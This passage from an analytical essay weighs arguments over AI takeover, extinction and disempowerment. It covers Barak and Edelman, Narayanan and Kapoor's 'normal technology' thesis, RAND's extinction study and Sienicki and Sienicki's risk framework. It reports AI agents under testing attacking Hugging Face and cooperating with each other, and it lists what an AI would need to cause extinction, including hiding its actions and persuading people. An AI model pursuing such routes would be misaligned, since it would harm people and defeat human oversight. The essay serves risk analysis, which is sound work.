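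The argument from chaos has a gap too. An agent can pursue a distant goal without predicting the distant future, provided it can keep correcting its course. A driver crossing a country doesn't need to know where every other car will be in six hours. Small short-term advantages also add up. If two companies start at the same size and one grows 1 per cent a month faster, it will be 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years, even if neither can forecast beyond the next month.

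### What has changed since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's premises concerned the technology of the time. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they gave a reason to expect trouble with long tasks. If each step has a probability d of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after H steps is

(1 − d)ᴴ.

With d at 1 per cent, a learner completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, the same odds the plotters face. On a 1,000-step task, it reaches the reward so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from.

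The premise about reinforcement learning is now out of date. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models for programming and other long computer tasks, and the successful runs on Zero Energy lasted many hours. The formula still holds, but d, the rate of dead ends, has fallen, partly because training now starts with a model that has already learned a great deal from text. A model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a task of about 0.22/d steps, so halving d doubles the length of task it can manage at that success rate.

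AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that length was eight hours in spring 2026 and kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about mid-2029. This is a long extrapolation from tasks where success is easy to check.

Barak and Edelman's main claim has held up better. By their definition, breaking into a network is a short-term goal, however many hours it takes, because anyone can check the result at the end. Setting a company's strategy for ten years is a long-term goal, and no AI has yet had time to show that it can do this better than people with AI advisers.

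Barak and Edelman also argued that a system trained on separate short tasks would have no reason to sacrifice its score on one task to do better on later ones. But during the attack on Hugging Face, agents risked their own results to help others, which shows that an agent's aim can extend beyond its own task. This is only partly a counterexample, because Barak and Edelman allowed that longer-term goals could arise if they were linked to what training rewarded, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate.

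Nobody has properly run the contest they proposed. Zero Energy had no defenders, with or without AI. Safeguards on leading commercial models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack. People can't rely on AI systems that refuse their requests or, if Karnofsky is right, side with their opponents.

### Normal technology and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People gain power from tools, including AI, so better AI can strengthen people as well as machines. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading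 people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated the normal-technology thesis as a causal claim that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They concluded that institutions have many chances to intervene. They also argued that people can control AI without first giving it human values, and that such control does not look particularly hard.

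Their view has changed little since. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan still expected AI's large effects to take decades. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, which they would need to do to improve themselves without people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

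The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which its present limits would be a poor guide to what it could do. It also argues that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most careful. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to adopt it.

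AI Futures Project accepts that some events are impossible to predict but sees no reason why the best human forecasters should mark the limit. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and later observers would have thought the same of superforecasters and then of teams with software. On control, the group compares a superintelligent opponent to a hostile spy agency. An organisation with such an enemy needs good passwords and also has to know whether its own staff are loyal. A 2026 essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, makes many of the same points with another year's evidence.

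The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fully support either side. It harmed an outside company while OpenAI was still testing, so at least one serious risk arose before deployment. Yet ordinary security precautions would probably have stopped it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is possible, but gives less support to their confidence that companies will achieve it.

The barriers that slow AI's benefits may do little to slow an attacker. An attacker can use a new system without the approval, training and insurance that a hospital needs before relying on one.

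### Killing everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. He described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three ways AI might cause extinction, counting only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation.

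Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads, and people live too far apart for these to hit them all. Burning cities and forests would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

The team considered a pandemic more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent. Vermeer thought that a combination of engineered diseases could come close, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. Even much simpler biological work is hard in practice, as the laboratory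 trial with 153 novices showed.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though an AI would have to get them made without inspectors noticing.

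An AI would need four things to succeed, according to the study:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people once society began to collapse.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but he could not rule it out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarised the finding as that extinction was unlikely at present, though AI could still do great damage if somebody gave it such a goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer opposed halting AI development. He recommended having fewer nuclear weapons, limiting the gases and watching more closely for new diseases,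 because these measures would help whoever the attacker was.

The requirement that a machine have extinction as its objective seems too strict. A machine could cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as land and energy, which Bostrom argues would be useful for almost any goal. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not be an accident is more convincing for the three means he studied than for all possible means.

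Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study starts at the wrong point. Once an AI controlled a country as a government does, it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have no reason to hurry. On this view, the hard part is gaining control, and the choice of weapon matters much less. The objection is good, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain control.

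Of the harms considered so far, extinction comes closest to being one that an AI system could cause but no group of people could. A government could in principle build the necessary chemical plants or laboratories. But it would need thousands of workers to help kill their own families, and its own members would also have to die. A machine that could run its own power stations and factories would have neither problem. No such machine exists, and current AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

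### Disempowerment without a massacre

People could also lose control of their future while remaining alive and even comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) calls this permanent disempowerment and distinguishes it from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It defines disempowerment as people losing any meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster, since governments and companies might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back.

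This makes the RAND study less reassuring. An AI that ruled people would not need to reach every remote village or run its own factories, because people could keep working for it. It would still need to control important systems and prevent people from taking them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate risks by their source. In AI-driven risk, a system pursues a harmful course by itself. In AI-enabled risk, people use a system to do harm, as in a coup. In sociotechnical risk, the harm comes from how institutions use AI, such as when companies cut precautions to keep up with competitors. The attack on Hugging Face was partly AI-driven, because no person chose the target, and partly sociotechnical, because OpenAI resumed its tests after several warnings.

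They break each path to catastrophe into steps and ask for separate evidence at each one. An AI would have to do something harmful, the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and recovery would have to become impossible. Evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can begin something harmful, but the company stopped them and recovered.

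Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction. They describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. A widening gap need not mean danger if the safeguards were initially much stronger than necessary. The paper is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, and it does not settle the disputes between the others.

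### What would count against each side

Each of these arguments rests on a premise that future evidence could weaken.

| Argument | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: numbers are enough | Huge groups of AI systems act together, including those people rely on | Models from different companies regularly expose each other's plots in realistic tests |
| Davidson and colleagues: machines replace soldiers and officials | Machines do the necessary jobs and obey unlawful orders | Models go on refusing such orders even when their owners try to retrain them |
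| Barak and Edelman: people with AI tools can compete | Long-term planning gives AI little advantage, and the tools stay loyal | Companies run by AI consistently beat companies run by people with equally good AI tools |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions have time to intervene | Limits outside the model hold back its power | AI easily beats expert teams at forecasting, or causes severe harm before institutions can respond |
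| Vermeer: extinction requires four abilities | An AI without any one of them would fail | Somebody describes a workable route to extinction that needs only three |

Some of these tests would take years, since nobody can judge a ten-year strategy after six months. Others could begin soon. For example, AISI could rerun Zero Energy with a human security team defending the network, give the team the same model as the attacker, and see which side wins.
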